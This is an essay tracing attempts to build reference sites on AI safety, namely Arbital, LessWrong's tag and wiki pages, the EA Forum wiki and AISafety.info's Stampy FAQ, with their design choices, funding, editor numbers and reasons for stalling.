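Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan had always included rewards for writers. "I designed a solution from the start, I'm not stupid," he wrote, and added that the team hadn't built it in time. He had never expected any of the versions that did exist to attract many users, and had told the team so. According to Andreev, the two had argued about this throughout 2015. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give useful feedback on a product they hadn't seen working, and that he could bring in users once it was ready.

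Andreev admits that they never tested this and that waiting might have been better. But finishing everything Yudkowsky had in mind would have taken about ten years at the team's pace, or somewhat less with the larger team. Andreev estimates that they built perhaps 15% of it, and they followed Yudkowsky's direction for only a year and a half. The order of work was also a problem, because the plan began with explanations, which depended on unpaid writers, and left rating and karma, the features most likely to reward good writing, until the end.

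### One user, three managers and no test

Andreev had taken comfort from an essay in which the investor Paul Graham said it was acceptable to build a product for a single user at first. As Andreev read it, this works only if that person uses the product heavily and resembles later users. Yudkowsky met neither condition. Even he did not use many of the features he asked for, and Andreev could think of few people besides college textbook writers who write such long and complex explanations. The team built an elaborate question-and-answer system that received hardly any questions. They also let users set up private copies of the whole site.

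A commenter who asked about Yudkowsky's official position was told it was "Advisor", but in practice he had decided which features to build and how they should work. The project did not recover after the team took over from him. Three people now discussed every decision down to the smallest detail, and progress slowed. Andreev had sole control of Arbital 2.0 and a plan that he fully understood, but he still didn't finish it. The project lost a lot of time to confusion over who was in charge, but better management alone would not have produced more writers.

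Several commenters thought the team should have found out much earlier whether anyone would write. One with startup experience listed ways to test the main assumptions with little work. Before building any software, the team could have asked people to write explanations. It could then have spent a week on a plain website to see whether readers liked the new format, and put a newsletter sign-up under a single guide to see whether they wanted more.

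The Arbital team knew how to test demand for a feature before building it. In October 2016, Yudkowsky and Andreev's technical page on odds had a "Check my understanding" button that led only to the words "Coming soon!". A hidden comment in the page's source explains that they wanted to see whether anybody would click on it. The test measured reader interest and did not address Arbital's shortage of writers.

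Simply asking potential writers might not have worked either. Qiaochu_Yuan promised to think about the invitation and later admitted feeling some pressure to sound enthusiastic. Many people who said they loved the idea of intuitive mathematics meant that they would love to read it. Only a request for a finished page by a set date could have shown who would write, and making one in 2015 would have taken almost no effort. The lack of such a test seems the most convincing explanation for Arbital's failure, because the result would have warned the founders whatever the reason for people's reluctance, although it would not have shown them how to overcome it.

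Burnout mainly helps explain when Arbital closed. It probably ended Arbital 2.0, just when the bloggers' replies were encouraging. But Andreev first burnt out after two years of work on a site that few people used, so burnout can't explain why the site was so empty in 2016.

The founders also made little effort to find readers. One commenter searched LessWrong and found no links to Arbital outside the old wiki. Another thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers if he had shared one good essay a month on Facebook, and assumed he was holding back until the site was finished. Yudkowsky had kept writing about AI alignment on Arbital while the rest of the team worked on mathematics. One commenter rated those articles above Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety, and another had found them only by accident.

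## LessWrong's tag and wiki pages since 2020

Arbital depended on volunteers to write lessons from scratch. In 2020 the team that runs LessWrong took the easier approach of tagging existing posts. The site already had more than a decade of them, many of which explained a concept well, and readers mainly needed help finding them. According to the announcements on LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*, the team let readers filter posts about the coronavirus by tag in March, added more tags as an experiment in April, and let members create their own in July. It has since moved both the old LessWrong wiki and Arbital into the same system.

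### How a tag page works

A tag page has an editable description above a list of the posts with that tag. While planning the system, one team member reasoned that people who come across an unfamiliar term want either an explanation of it or everything else on the subject, and that a single link could take them to a page with both.

The votes that keep a post on the list also set the default order, and they are separate from the post's own score. In a copy of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page from the spring of 2025, the first post is Yudkowsky's "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", with 98 points. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", a forecast with 533 points, is more than 80 places lower. If enough people have voted, the order favours posts that are directly about takeoff over posts that are just popular.

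In the *Tagging FAQ*, the LessWrong team asks members to treat a tag as a curated list and to leave out weak posts and those that barely touch on the subject. Members often haven't done this. The AI Takeoff list, for example, includes parody lyrics to a Rihanna song, with a score of −2, and a post titled "OpenAI Credit Account (2510$)".

The team's rule of thumb is that a new tag should have at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. It reviews every new tag and deletes duplicates. It also maintains six broad core tags, such as AI and Rationality, which readers can use to filter the front page. The team aims to have these on every relevant post but tells volunteers not to worry about adding them to old posts, where more specific tags are generally more useful. Tags are also graded on the quality of their descriptions. Every tag starts as a stub, and only tagging moderators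 can raise it to C, B or A class.

### Moving the old wiki

In September 2020 the old LessWrong wiki still drew about 2,000 page views a day, probably more than Arbital had in 2016. The LessWrong team imported 573 pages and 266,000 words from the old wiki, an average of about 464 words a page, which is close to the screenful Yudkowsky had asked for in 2009. The team hoped members would keep the pages up to date once the pages were part of an active site.

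*Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, by Ruben Bloom (username Ruby), lists what became of each page. Bloom is the team member who made most of the decisions.

| What the team did with the page | Pages | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made it a new tag | 76 | 13% | Intelligence Explosion, Whole Brain Emulation |
| Merged it with an existing tag | 111 | 19% | AI Takeoff, Orthogonality Thesis, Value Learning |
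| Kept it as a wiki-only page, which can't label posts | 386 | 67% | AGI Sputnik Moment, Subgoal Stomp |

A page became wiki-only if its concept was too obscure, overlapped heavily with another one, or wasn't really a concept. Ruby thought that three to five nearly identical tags on one post would make tags less useful, and preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas that linked to the related pages. But the team wanted to switch off the old wiki eventually, so Ruby kept almost anything of substance. The list includes chat logs from 11 April 2009.

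A commenter on Nathan Young's *What wiki-editing features would make you use the LessWrong wiki more?* (2023) noticed that wiki-only pages did not appear on the Concepts page, the site's index of tags, which had only one link about the import. Readers could therefore reach two thirds of the old wiki's pages only by searching or following a link from elsewhere.

The merged pages took the most work because somebody had to combine two texts by hand. Volunteers helped, and the team announced on 24 November 2020 that the import was complete.

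### One merged page: AI Takeoff

The Singularity Institute's project had updated the old LessWrong wiki's article *AI takeoff*, among others, in 2012. The article defined takeoff as "a point in the future" when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) becomes very powerful, probably by improving itself. It then described a soft takeoff, which would last years or decades, and a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", which would take minutes, days or months. At the bottom, it linked to one blog post, Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", and six works from elsewhere.

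LessWrong's new tag on AI takeoff had a two-sentence description. The first sentence defined takeoff as the process in which an AGI goes from some threshold, often human level, to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. The second mentioned a debate over whether this would be slow or fast.

The AI Alignment Forum shares these pages with LessWrong. In the revision history of the Forum's *AI Takeoff* page, Ruby put the old article's history before the tag's, so the tag's two-sentence first version comes straight after the old article's last version. This makes it look as if somebody deleted the article and replaced it with those two sentences, but nobody did. A later edit restored the old article below the new opening.

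That edit kept the passages on soft and hard takeoff almost word for word. It removed the old definition and a prediction that AGI would probably gain computing power and other resources. It added a row of links to related pages and a note that "slow" and "fast" correspond to "soft" and "hard". Somebody later added that people sometimes casually call AI takeoff "AI FOOM", which doesn't quite fit the text below it, where only a hard takeoff is FOOM.

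The merged page also lost Ray Kurzweil's name. The old wiki listed him with Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec as preferring a soft takeoff, but the merged page reads "Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and have all expressed the view". His name is already missing from the imported copy of the old text, so the conversion software probably dropped it before anyone edited the page. On 30 December 2024 a member called Dakara changed "refers to" to "is" in the opening of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* and tidied some apostrophes, but the broken sentence was still there in 2025.

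In under two months in early 2025, members applied the tag to 18 posts, according to the Alignment Forum's activity log, but nobody edited the description. Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff", the only blog post that the old article recommended, is now more than 80 places down the list of tagged posts, though a footnote still cites it. The list also includes a popular September 2024 post titled "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'", but the description does not mention that members disagree about what "slow" means.

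### Moving Arbital

By early 2025, nobody could register or log in to Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong, and announced the result that February in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about alignment, nearly as much text as the team had imported from the entire old wiki. The team picked 19 pages for people who didn't know where to begin, including the Bayes guide and the page on the orthogonality thesis. It also noted where the vocabulary had changed. For example, what Yudkowsky had called a "context disaster" is now usually called misgeneralisation.

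The team rebuilt many of Arbital's features as well.

| Feature | How it works on LessWrong |
|---|---|
| Lens | Another version of a page, in a tab beside the main one |
| Like | A public vote for a page or lens, which affects the page's ranking but nobody's karma |
| Summary | Text that appears when a reader hovers over a link; without one, the reader sees the page's first paragraph |
| Redlink | A red link to a page that nobody has written yet |
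| Claim | A statement to which readers can assign a probability |
| Reading paths and prerequisites | Read-only on Arbital's old pages; authors can't add them to new ones |

Redlinks let a writer mention an idea that needs a page without writing the page first. Claims were imported from Arbital, but LessWrong had once offered almost the same feature through a service run by Ought, a non-profit research organisation. When Ought closed the service, LessWrong froze the existing predictions. Members could also create wiki-only pages for the first time, because most of Arbital's pages made little sense as tags.

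The Arbital team had spent much of its time on reading paths. LessWrong preserved only the existing ones, so the Bayes guide still works as a guide, but nobody can use the same software to write another.

The team welcomed changes to stubs and other unfinished pages. It set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to the best Arbital pages, especially those in the voice of a single author. This protects Yudkowsky's essays from well-meant edits, but also means that a member who thinks one is wrong probably can't just rewrite it.

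### Whose edits to accept

Lenses are meant for that situation. When someone asked what they were for, a commenter called deciding which edits to accept "the central problem of any wiki system". An expert may think they could write a much better version of a Wikipedia article, but doing so takes a lot of work, and the previous writer, who is attached to the old version, will probably argue for restoring it. On LessWrong, the expert can write a new lens and leave the old text alone. The site orders a page's lenses by how many people like them, so a better version can eventually take the original's place. The commenter also hoped lenses would stop wiki pages from sounding as if a committee had written them.

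LessWrong had this problem. In the 2023 discussion, one member recalled creating a page soon after the new wiki opened. At least one of the site's developers disliked it, and after some back and forth the member felt unwelcome and gave up contributing. Another member had added some personal views on decision theory to the main wiki, and somebody removed them. That member found the removal understandable but still had nowhere on the wiki to put the material.

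On Arbital, lenses had mostly served readers with different backgrounds. One commenter remembered separate versions for programmers, decision theorists and ordinary people. LessWrong's lenses are more for writers who disagree. Several people found the word "lens" confusing and suggested "version" or "perspective" instead.

Gwern, who used to clear spam from the old wiki, had already suggested a different answer. Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team had said that he wanted the site to host more personal, regularly updated reference pages, and was considering importing Arbital. In *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis*, Gwern began by warning that people fed up with Wikipedia often start wikis where everyone can have their own version of an article, but that none Gwern knew of had really succeeded. There are so few editors that the parallel versions are soon abandoned. The wikis that succeed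 generally have one shared version of each page, which a small group mostly writes and controls.

Gwern's plan was to keep the shared version and add to it:

1. Each page has a consensus entry at the top, which anyone can edit or revert as on an ordinary wiki.
2. Below it, the software displays signed entries from individual members, one after another.
3. Only the person who signed an entry can change it. They can use it to criticise the consensus entry, collect links or just think aloud.
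4. If a personal entry wins general acceptance, someone copies it into the consensus entry.

Habryka objected that people don't divide a subject into the same concepts. In his view, wikis do well where the divisions are obvious, as in a video game, whose programmers have already sorted it into enemies and levels. They decay where a subject can reasonably be divided in many ways, and part of the appeal of a personal wiki is that its author can choose the divisions. Gwern answered that a personal entry would not need a consensus entry above it. The alignment researcher TurnTrout, for example, could have a signed page about his own idea, "Reward is not the optimization target". If the phrase later became common jargon, someone could copy his text into a shared page and leave the original as a historical record.

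Both designs let a dissenter publish without the first author's consent. But a lens is a complete alternative article, and a reader who stays on the first tab may never see it. In Gwern's design, the dissent could be two sentences long, and everyone who scrolled down would find it. His design seems a better fit for LessWrong, which was short of editors, because contributing takes less work. Gwern's warning about parallel versions applies to both designs, but more strongly to lenses, because somebody has to write and maintain each one in full. The commenter who explained lenses conceded that the question of whose edits to accept comes up only after you have solved "does anyone care about this wiki?"

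### How pages rank

Likes also determine the order in which the redesigned Concepts page lists pages. Each like counts as much as a strong vote from the member who gave it, the heavier of the two kinds of vote members can cast on posts. A page's score is that of its highest-scoring lens.

In the team's own example, page A has a score of 30, one of its lenses has a score of 50, and page B has a score of 40. Page A counts as 50, the larger of its two scores, so it appears above page B even though B scores higher than A's main text. A good new lens can therefore lift a page whose original text is weak, but a page can't rise just because it has many versions. Five lenses with 10 likes' worth of votes each would beat page B if the software added them up, but they count as only 10.

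Soon after the import, a commenter pointed out that this order buried some heavily used tags. Rationality Quotes had 136 tagged posts, but nobody had liked the page, so readers had to click many times to reach it. The commenter suggested ranking pages by something like

(*k* + 10) × (*t* + 10),

where *k* is the page's score and *t* is the number of posts with the tag. Rationality Quotes would then get 10 × 146 = 1,460. A page with a score of 50 and only five posts would get 60 × 15 = 900 and drop below it. The commenter admitted that readers would find such a ranking hard to understand.

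A member of the team replied that having many posts is not in itself a reason to rank a page highly, and that anyone who disagreed could like the page. The team member added that much of the existing score came from votes they and a colleague, Ben Pace, had cast while going through the pages. The ranking therefore began largely as two people's recommendations, and will stay close to that unless many others vote. A newcomer looking at the Concepts page has no obvious way to know this.

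### Too few editors

One explanation offered in 2009 for the old wiki's stubs was that editing earned no karma. In June 2021 the LessWrong team let members vote on each revision, and the votes gave the editor karma. Every page also credited its contributors and could show which parts each had written. In the Arbital announcement, the team conceded that voting on revisions "didn't quite work out" as a reward for good contributions. Even if it had, it wouldn't have shown readers which pages were good. Likes help with that, but they give the writer no karma.

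By August 2023, Vladimir Nesov was describing "near-absent editor engagement". He attributed this to the site's lack of standard wiki tools, which made it impractical to protect a page from bad edits and so less worthwhile to improve one. Young repeated the point and asked members which features would get them to edit more. Some wanted a quick way to revert changes, or automatic lists of the pages that link to a given page. But one person who had created several pages called the work "kind of a slog" because nobody else helped. This person responded to the idea of thank-you pages for editors with "I don't want thanks, I want colleagues." The Czech Wikipedian who commented on Arbital's failure had said much the same about what keeps volunteers going.

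One reader listed several reasons for avoiding the tag and wiki pages, including that a "Read more" button hides most of any long description and that nothing indicates whether a page is accurate. To find out what a concept such as calibration means, this reader would look for a highly rated post instead.

In *Improving the LessWrong Wiki*, Young (2022) asked for a score on every page and a way to show disputed changes beside the text. The likes and lenses introduced in 2025 roughly provide both. But in July 2025, five months after the Arbital import, skunnavakkam (2025) asked in *skunnavakkam's Shortform* how useful a wiki for alignment would be, since there didn't seem to be one. Someone pointed to the Arbital pages. The reply was that LessWrong's wiki did not work as a resource like Wikipedia, because readers had to click through to posts to learn anything.

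Garrett Baker, another member, agreed. He wrote that most tags were still stubs and that nearly every article that hadn't come from Arbital was bad. When he needed a good explanation to link to, he had learnt to search the posts and ignore the tags. He would have preferred a few well-developed articles to many poor ones. The page about the wiki itself was also neglected. Ruby edited the text of LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* on 24 November 2020, the day the team announced the end of the first import. The next edit, in the Alignment Forum's copy, is dated 15 February 2025.

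Habryka defended the basic design by arguing that, for most concepts, the best reference is the post that introduced the idea. He thought a wiki that repeated the posts would waste effort and give too much authority to whoever edited it. Yudkowsky had taken a very similar position in 2009, but he expected editors to choose the links and explain why each one mattered, whereas the new system gets most of its links from votes. In early tests, the LessWrong team had found that working the best essays into each page by hand took too much labour. Tagging a post is much easier than writing an explanation, so it is more realistic to ask volunteers to do it.

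His defence is convincing for the list of posts but less so for the description at the top, which newcomers read first and which helps most with research debt. On the AI Takeoff page, the list of relevant posts kept growing, but for more than four years nobody fixed a faulty sentence that anyone could have repaired in a minute.

Habryka also thought people expected too much of wikis. Few succeed, and a wiki whose entries become the standard references for a field is very rare outside subjects like video games. He said Scholarpedia, Muehlhauser's model in 2012, had published one article so far that year. He admitted that LessWrong's wiki had many flaws and had not been a priority for quite a while, but he believed somebody could make it the default reference for alignment, mostly by improving the articles and getting people to read them. He expected getting readers to be difficult, because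 a post gets a burst of them on the day it appears, while a wiki page has no natural publication date. Most of the wiki's value so far had come from people who found it through search engines.

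## The EA Forum wiki and what its readers and editors did

Many people in the effective altruism (EA) movement give high priority to the risks of AI, and the wiki on its forum covers AI safety alongside subjects such as charitable giving and career choice. It uses the same kind of tag system as LessWrong's, but it had a paid editor for its first year or so. It is unusual among these projects because an outsider evaluated it and published figures on who wrote it, how many people read it and what it cost.

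### A wiki with a paid editor

Members of the effective altruism movement had tried to build wikis before. One started on Wikia, which had also hosted the first LessWrong wiki, and later moved to EA Hub. A later visitor found the link broken and asked whether the wiki still existed. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, created a set of short articles called EA Concepts, then gave it a lower priority and never returned to it.

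In early 2021 Aaron Gertler of CEA announced a new wiki on the Forum itself, with Pablo Stafforini, a Wikipedia editor for 17 years, as its editor. One commenter asked why a separate wiki was better than adding the movement's ideas to Wikipedia. Stafforini replied in *In-page search for pages to link to*, a Forum thread about the launch, that he had tried this for a few months and been disappointed. He also thought many of the movement's ideas, such as patient philanthropy (investing money now to give later), would definitely fail Wikipedia's notability requirement.

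A first grant of $17,000 paid for six months of work, and Stafforini wrote 80,000 words in that time. He began the public wiki with about 150 one-sentence stubs to give other editors something to work from. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of grants, lists another $34,200 for the next six months. About 55% of that was Stafforini's salary, and he could spend the rest on assistants and contractors.

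Max Daniel, who evaluated the second grant, hoped the wiki would reduce research debt, because its editors would have to decide which works on a subject mattered most and which claims were in dispute. He worried mainly that most similar projects fail, and gave Arbital and the old LessWrong wiki as examples. He would have liked an analysis of why they failed and an explicit case for why this one might not. He also thought Stafforini could perhaps have written less at first and shown it to readers sooner, which is much the same argument that Andreev had made, and lost, at Arbital.

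An anonymous commenter on the launch thread was more worried about upkeep. Gertler had guessed that 15 to 20 hours of volunteer time a month would keep the wiki going if nobody was paid. The commenter, who had used a former employer's wiki, was sure this was far too low. Gertler explained that he had meant a bare minimum. For the wiki to flourish, he would want about three hours a year for each of 500 articles, or 125 hours a month, which is close to a full-time job.

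He also argued that a wiki of concepts, with articles on topics such as wild animal suffering, goes out of date more slowly than a company wiki, where a page of office instructions becomes wrong as soon as someone changes a password. The argument is weaker for AI safety, where people have come to disagree about the meaning of even a basic term like "slow takeoff".

### The editing festival

In *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun!*, Gertler (2021) asked members to spend a month tagging posts and improving articles. A very small number of people were doing most of this work, and he hoped the festival would get many more into the habit. It ran from 7 April to 7 May 2021, with at least $5,000 in prizes that the winners could direct to charities. Members applied about 30 tags the day before the announcement and about 300 the day after.

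Views of the tag and wiki pages also rose, from 4,400 over a similar period at the start of the year to about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May. A small part of the increase came from a test that sent readers of EA Concepts to the new wiki. Members also tagged every post that had at least 25 karma, which made many good older posts easier to find.

Tagging soon fell back to roughly its old rate, and almost all the edits to articles had come from three people: Stafforini, his paid assistant and Michael Aird, a researcher who won $2,000 of the prize money. Tagging attracted at least one person who had written only a single comment on the Forum before, and she applied more than 800 tags. Someone can skim a post and tag it in seconds, but to write an entry they have to understand the subject and be willing to let others correct them.

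### What the evaluator counted

Later that year Stafforini and Daniel commissioned an evaluation from Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues report in *September-December 2021* that the fund paid him $1,700 for 30 hours of work. He spent between 50 and 80 hours on it. Stafforini and Daniel both reviewed the evaluation before publication, so it was not fully independent. But Sempere began with a sceptical to negative view of the wiki, and much of his evaluation was unflattering.

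He had traffic data from CEA, counts of edits, the grantmakers' stated reasons and Stafforini's own estimates of his hours and output. Sempere, in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, gives these main figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Grants up to the evaluation | $51,200 |
| Words on the wiki, September 2021 | 115,000 |
| Written by Stafforini | 65,000 |
| Imported from EA Concepts | 32,000 |
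| Written by volunteers | 18,000 |
| Page views, October 2020 to October 2021 | 68,627 |
| Stafforini's working hours per year | 1,040 to 1,800 |

Sempere considered the writing inexpensive. The grants come to 79 cents for each word Stafforini published, or about 25 cents counting the 200,000 words in his private notes. Only the second figure is below the 30 cents a word that Sempere lists for experienced freelance writers, and nobody else could read the notes. Each page view cost about 75 cents, compared with Sempere's estimate of about 10 cents for a view of Rob Miles's videos explaining AI safety.

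He also counted wiki edits by the people whom Gertler's team had thanked after the festival.

| Editor | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stafforini | 2,142 | 67.5% |
| Aird | 734 | 23.1% |
| evelynciara | 49 | 1.5% |
| 33 others | 250 | 7.9% |

Stafforini and Aird made 90.6% of these 3,175 edits. More than 100 other people on the list made none and were presumably thanked for tagging. The list also leaves out Stafforini's assistant, so the true share of paid work was probably higher. Sempere didn't break any of the figures down by subject, so it's unclear from them how much of the reading or editing was about AI.

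The reported reading times differ. Ben West of CEA reported 65,000 views and 1,800 hours of reading for the year. Sempere's figures were 68,627 views and an average of 77 seconds per page, from which he calculated 1,016 hours. Multiplying those two numbers gives about 1,470 hours. He described the two sources as roughly the same, but only the view counts are close.

His best-known finding is that readers spent about one hour on the wiki for every hour Stafforini worked on it. This estimate uses the 1,800-hour figure and assumes Stafforini worked his usual 35 hours a week all year, but he had been working about 20 hours a week in the months before the evaluation. Depending on the figures used, readers spent between 0.6 and 1.7 hours on the wiki for each hour Stafforini worked.

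### Newcomers and researchers

The grantmakers had hoped the wiki would bring newcomers into the movement and help researchers find existing work. Sempere tested the first hope mainly by checking whether less experienced members had become editors, and found that few had. Of the 36 people on his list with at least one edit, 21 had more than 1,000 karma. Six had less than 100, and they made 12 edits between them. He also thought newcomers could have gained similar benefits by writing posts and comments instead.

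But Daniel had expected the wiki's readers to be mostly newcomers, and the evaluation contains very little about them. Page views don't show who the readers were or what they understood afterwards. Aird had a very positive experience and often sent entries to newcomers, but he was the second most active editor and not a typical user.

On research, Sempere worried that the wiki's articles were not aimed at anyone in particular. An editor might write a good literature review on a subject that no researcher needed to look up. He had not used the wiki much himself, although he had occasionally found the tags useful. He concluded that the wiki had probably not helped research, or not yet.

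He was careful not to treat hours of reading as hours saved. He pointed out that people spend very little time on a Google search, yet it saves them a lot. A researcher who finds the right paper after a minute on a tag page might save an afternoon, while someone who browses for an hour out of curiosity might save nothing. The traffic data would give the second person 60 times as much weight. The data also exclude any time people spent on the posts they found through the wiki.

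If Stafforini worked 1,800 hours in the year, each of the 68,627 page views had to save a reader an average of about 94 seconds, after subtracting reading time, for the wiki to save as much time as he spent on it. That seems achievable for a page that replaces a search through old posts, but nobody measured it. Even if the wiki saved that much time, it might have been a poor use of Stafforini's, because he could have done research instead and Sempere assumed that most readers were less experienced than he was.

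### A mixed verdict

Sempere thought the wiki was probably worth funding. Its output so far didn't seem valuable enough to justify the money, so the case for funding depended almost entirely on its future. He argued that even a wiki that eventually succeeded was unlikely to be an overwhelming success in its first year, and the Forum's audience had been doubling annually. Better software and fuller articles might also make the existing pages more useful.

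He thought the disappointing first year was stronger evidence against some hopes for the wiki than others. Daniel had believed that many members wanted a simple way to contribute, and the lack of volunteers was evidence against that. Anyone who had funded the wiki as infrastructure for later research had learned much less, because they already knew it would be difficult and slow.

This is a reasonable defence, but it could excuse almost any first-year result. To test it, the funders would have needed to set a target for readers or volunteer edits by a certain date, and Sempere didn't propose one. The forecasts he quoted from the prediction site Metaculus didn't help much either. Forecasters gave the wiki a 70% chance of continuing to exist and expected it to receive between 3% and 30% of the Forum's traffic.

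Stafforini's motivation was a more immediate problem. He had some burnout, which Sempere thought might have come from feeling that people didn't appreciate the wiki. The Forum had recently started letting members vote on wiki edits. Stafforini had expected this to increase participation, but he saw no sign that it had, and LessWrong's team had the same experience with the feature. Sempere advised him to write longer articles, perhaps publishing some as posts first to improve his motivation, and to try more ambitious projects alongside the wiki.

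### After 2021

The fund largely followed this advice. Daniel and colleagues gave Stafforini another $31,300 for five months, to spend 80% of his time on the wiki and 20% looking for something that might do more good. The three grants totaled $82,500, less than a fifth of what Muehlhauser had wanted for his scholarly wiki.

In April 2022 Aird was still encouraging people to add to the EA Forum wiki. MichaelA (2022), in *Propose and vote on potential EA Wiki articles / tags*, invited them to suggest entries they were unsure about so that others could vote. After that spring, at least two prominent pages went years without an edit. In April 2024 the most recent change to the entry on effective altruism was a small addition from May 2022, and in March 2026 the description on the *Wikis* page was still the one Stafforini had last edited on 16 April 2022. Other pages may have been edited more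 often, and a short definition can stay correct for years.

At the launch, Stafforini guessed there was a 65% chance that he would either work on the wiki full time for at least five years or find a suitable replacement. Those five years ended in 2026. He now directs Tlön, a small organisation that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk, and the wiki's FAQ doesn't name a successor.

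As of October 2026, anyone with a Forum account can still edit the EA Wiki, according to its FAQ, but the Forum's facilitation team vets new topics. A new topic has to be a central theme of at least three existing posts by different authors, none of them the person proposing it. It also needs a definition a couple of sentences long, but the team won't reject a useful topic for lacking a full entry.

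The team usually rejects pages about individuals and pages meant to establish a new term. In 2021 the wiki had room for an article on the economist Abhijit Banerjee, even though the topic was too narrow to be a useful tag. The FAQ still describes the wiki as an attempt at an encyclopedia, but these rules would better suit a system for labelling posts.

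## AISafety.info: written answers and the Stampy chatbot

The team behind AISafety.info starts with the questions people ask, whereas the editors of a wiki decide which concepts deserve a page. The project grew out of questions from viewers of Rob Miles's YouTube videos about AI safety. Around 2020, volunteers on his Discord server (a group chat) began compiling questions and answers. They called the project Stampy, also the name of a program that chats on the server, and at first kept the answers on a wiki. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, an early notice on the EA Forum, encouraged students to learn the subject by writing and organising answers there.

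AISafety.info focuses on human extinction caused by future AI systems that can outsmart people and act in ways nobody intended, according to its page *What is this site about?*. A criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack falls outside that focus, because the chatbot would be doing what its user asked. The site's editors want to inform readers, not campaign for a policy. They acknowledge that researchers often disagree, and they try to represent every major position.

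### From a question to a published answer

The team described its procedure in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) and in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*. In 2023 an answer went through these steps:

1. Somebody supplies a question. Readers can request an answer that the site lacks, and the team also ran monthly forum threads such as *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, where people could ask without first searching for an old answer.
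2. A writer picks a question from the list of those that nobody has started, or checks on Discord that a new one would suit the site.
3. The writer drafts an answer in a Google Doc. Anyone can suggest changes, and the writer can ask volunteers on Discord for feedback.
4. When the draft is ready, the writer asks the reviewers to look at it.
5. Once the answer is online, it has an edit button that opens the same Google Doc. Readers can leave comments there for the editors to deal with.

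Contributors could earn the right to edit everything directly. This put the project between the open LessWrong wiki and the closed one that Muehlhauser had planned. Writing for it was simpler than writing for Arbital, because each answer covered one question and didn't have to fit into a sequence.

### Too long to search, too short to help

The team thought that most FAQs are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. If the 280 answers online in October 2023 averaged 300 words, putting them all on one page would have made it 84,000 words long, about the length of a book. A page with only the 20 most common questions would take less than half an hour to read, but it wouldn't help readers with other questions.

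The solution was to show only a few example questions at first. When a reader clicks on one, the answer opens and related questions appear on the same page. Someone reading about why an AI might resist shutdown can open a question about confining it without losing their place. The search box matches questions by meaning, so readers don't have to guess the editors' wording.

*Stampy UI*, the page for AISafety.info's code, explains that the site's web address can record which questions are open, so people can share a particular set of answers as a link. The editors did this in monthly round-ups such as *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 3* (2023), where a single link opened all the listed answers. Other sites can also display the material. *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, an announcement by a separate website, lists in its credits a reading guide embedded from AISafety.info.

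The interface is less useful to people who don't yet know what to ask. Anne, a commenter who was not an AI expert, tried to read the introductory section, "New to AI Safety", as a complete beginner would. She reported that it meant "close to nothing". The section opened with the statement that AI systems had grown more capable, and she asked what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were.

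The home page of 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, opened with the claims that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and that it could lead to human extinction. Below these were links to four supporting claims: AI is advancing fast, it may pursue goals, it can win a conflict against us, and experts are highly concerned. Readers could also click on "Wait, AI will do what?" or "I need more arguments".

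This gives a beginner somewhere to start. But it presents the case for one conclusion, even though the site's editors promise to represent every major position. The page had no similar link to the views of researchers who think extinction is unlikely.

### Paying people to write

By early 2023 the team had working software and wanted more answers. It offered up to five fellows $2,500 a month each to write and edit full time for three months, which would cost $37,500 for all five. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a funder, had volunteered to pay for it. For a 40-hour week, the pay works out to about $14 an hour, compared with the $25 Muehlhauser had budgeted for staff in 2012.

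Applicants had until 6 March to write answers, improve existing ones and comment on other people's drafts, and the team chose fellows based on that work. Contributors could react to a helpful comment with a stamp, and the team took the stamps into account. Arbital's founders had never tested potential writers this way. The organisers also promised applicants the company of other learners, which one discouraged editor of LessWrong's wiki had wanted more than thanks.

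A second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023. The team chose the fellows mainly through a write-a-thon, a weekend of writing and editing that it organised with Apart Research in June. The best four entries won $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry picked at random won $200. Entrants could get help, but the organisers encouraged them to put one person in charge of each entry. The application form asked applicants to rank the people they would most like to work with.

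Steven Kaas, who had helped improve the LessWrong wiki in 2012, led the fellows. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's funding request from autumn 2023, describes a group of five to ten people who worked remotely on content, with Miles as quality control manager. The software developers were volunteers.

In July 2023 one member of the team put traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the project's web addresses, while another called it "pretty low". Around the time of the soft launch in October, Kaas counted 15,000 visitors in the previous 30 days. Every visitor opens at least one page, so even the lower figure means more than twice the EA Wiki's roughly 5,500 monthly page views in 2020 and 2021. Kaas warned that the number was not a good guide to longer-term traffic. The team had hardly advertised the site and planned its main launch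 around a video to Miles's much larger YouTube audience.

The team also recognised that a popular site could do harm. The views it presented might be wrong. It might also convince readers that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to align, and those readers could reasonably want it built sooner.

### Money since 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, all for fellowships. Together this was somewhat more than the EA Wiki's three grants combined. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for an additional fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay for software developers.

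*Keep Stampy Alive*, a later, undated appeal from AISafety.info, is much bleaker. "Stampy is about to die," the team wrote. It had cut its normal spending of about $12,000 a month to $6,000 by working with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, enough for three to four months. One copy of the page shows $395 in donations, about a day's spending at the normal rate.

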